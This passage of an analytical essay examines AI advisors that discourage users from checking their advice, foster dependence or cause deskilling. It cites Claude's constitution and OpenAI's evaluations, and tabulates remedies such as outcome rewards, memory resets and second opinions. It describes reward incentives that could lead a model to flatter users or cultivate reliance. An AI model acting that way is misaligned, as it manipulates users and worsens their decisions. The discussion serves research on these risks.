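*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior, and says that it directly shapes that behavior. A summary, *Claude's new constitution*, says Claude can treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". This principle supports leaving decisions to users, but also doing what they ask, so it might not have stopped Claude from writing a hundred romantic messages for someone who wanted a script. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the document gives little context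 on how Anthropic builds it into training. Without that context, outsiders can't tell whether the training rewards encourage Claude to follow the constitution's rules.

There is little published data on compliance with these rules. Search Engine Journal reports that a change to ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model cut responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behavior by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's own evaluations and clinician review. This is a relative reduction, so if 5% of responses fell short before, 1% to 1.75% would afterwards. The evaluations include a test for emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. That definition would not cover someone who forms no such attachment but stops having her contracts checked.

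OpenAI has also shared early results on how well its models follow an earlier version of the Model Spec across many scenarios, and reports both progress and room for improvement. For Claude, the nearest equivalent is Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations, which did not measure discouragement directly. To demonstrate compliance, a developer could publish how often its models discourage a specific check when their advice is wrong, and how often they do so when it is right.

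### Matching the remedy to the problem

Discouragement, dependence and deskilling need different remedies. The entries below draw on the experiments and on the implications of the models. No experiment has compared these remedies with one another.

| Remedy | Discouragement | Dependence | Deskilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward covering all decisions | Removes the incentive when a check would improve the decision | Removes the incentive when following the advisor makes decisions worse | Helps only if later unaided decisions count |
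| Ratings from people with no history with the advisor | Little effect | Removes the gain from costly cultivation, but not from flattery | No direct effect |
| Rewarded referrals, minus the cost of checking | Acts on it directly | May reduce it if users follow the referrals | Gives practice if users do the checking themselves |
| Cap on reliance | No effect on the incentive | Limits its size | Helps only if users make the remaining decisions themselves |
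| Memory resets | Little effect | Remove the incentive if sessions are short and reliance really resets | No effect |
| Second opinions on request | Make checking easier, if users ask | May lower reliance on the advisor | Untested |
| User answers first | Gives her a view the current answer hasn't influenced | Mixed results | Gives regular practice |
| Written rules | Depends on training and enforcement | Same | Rarely the target |

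The order in which developers introduce these remedies also matters. If a user too often sides with the wrong source, giving her more second opinions would make her decisions worse. She first needs either practice at judging advice, with feedback on whether she was right, or a second opinion that comes with evidence she can read herself.
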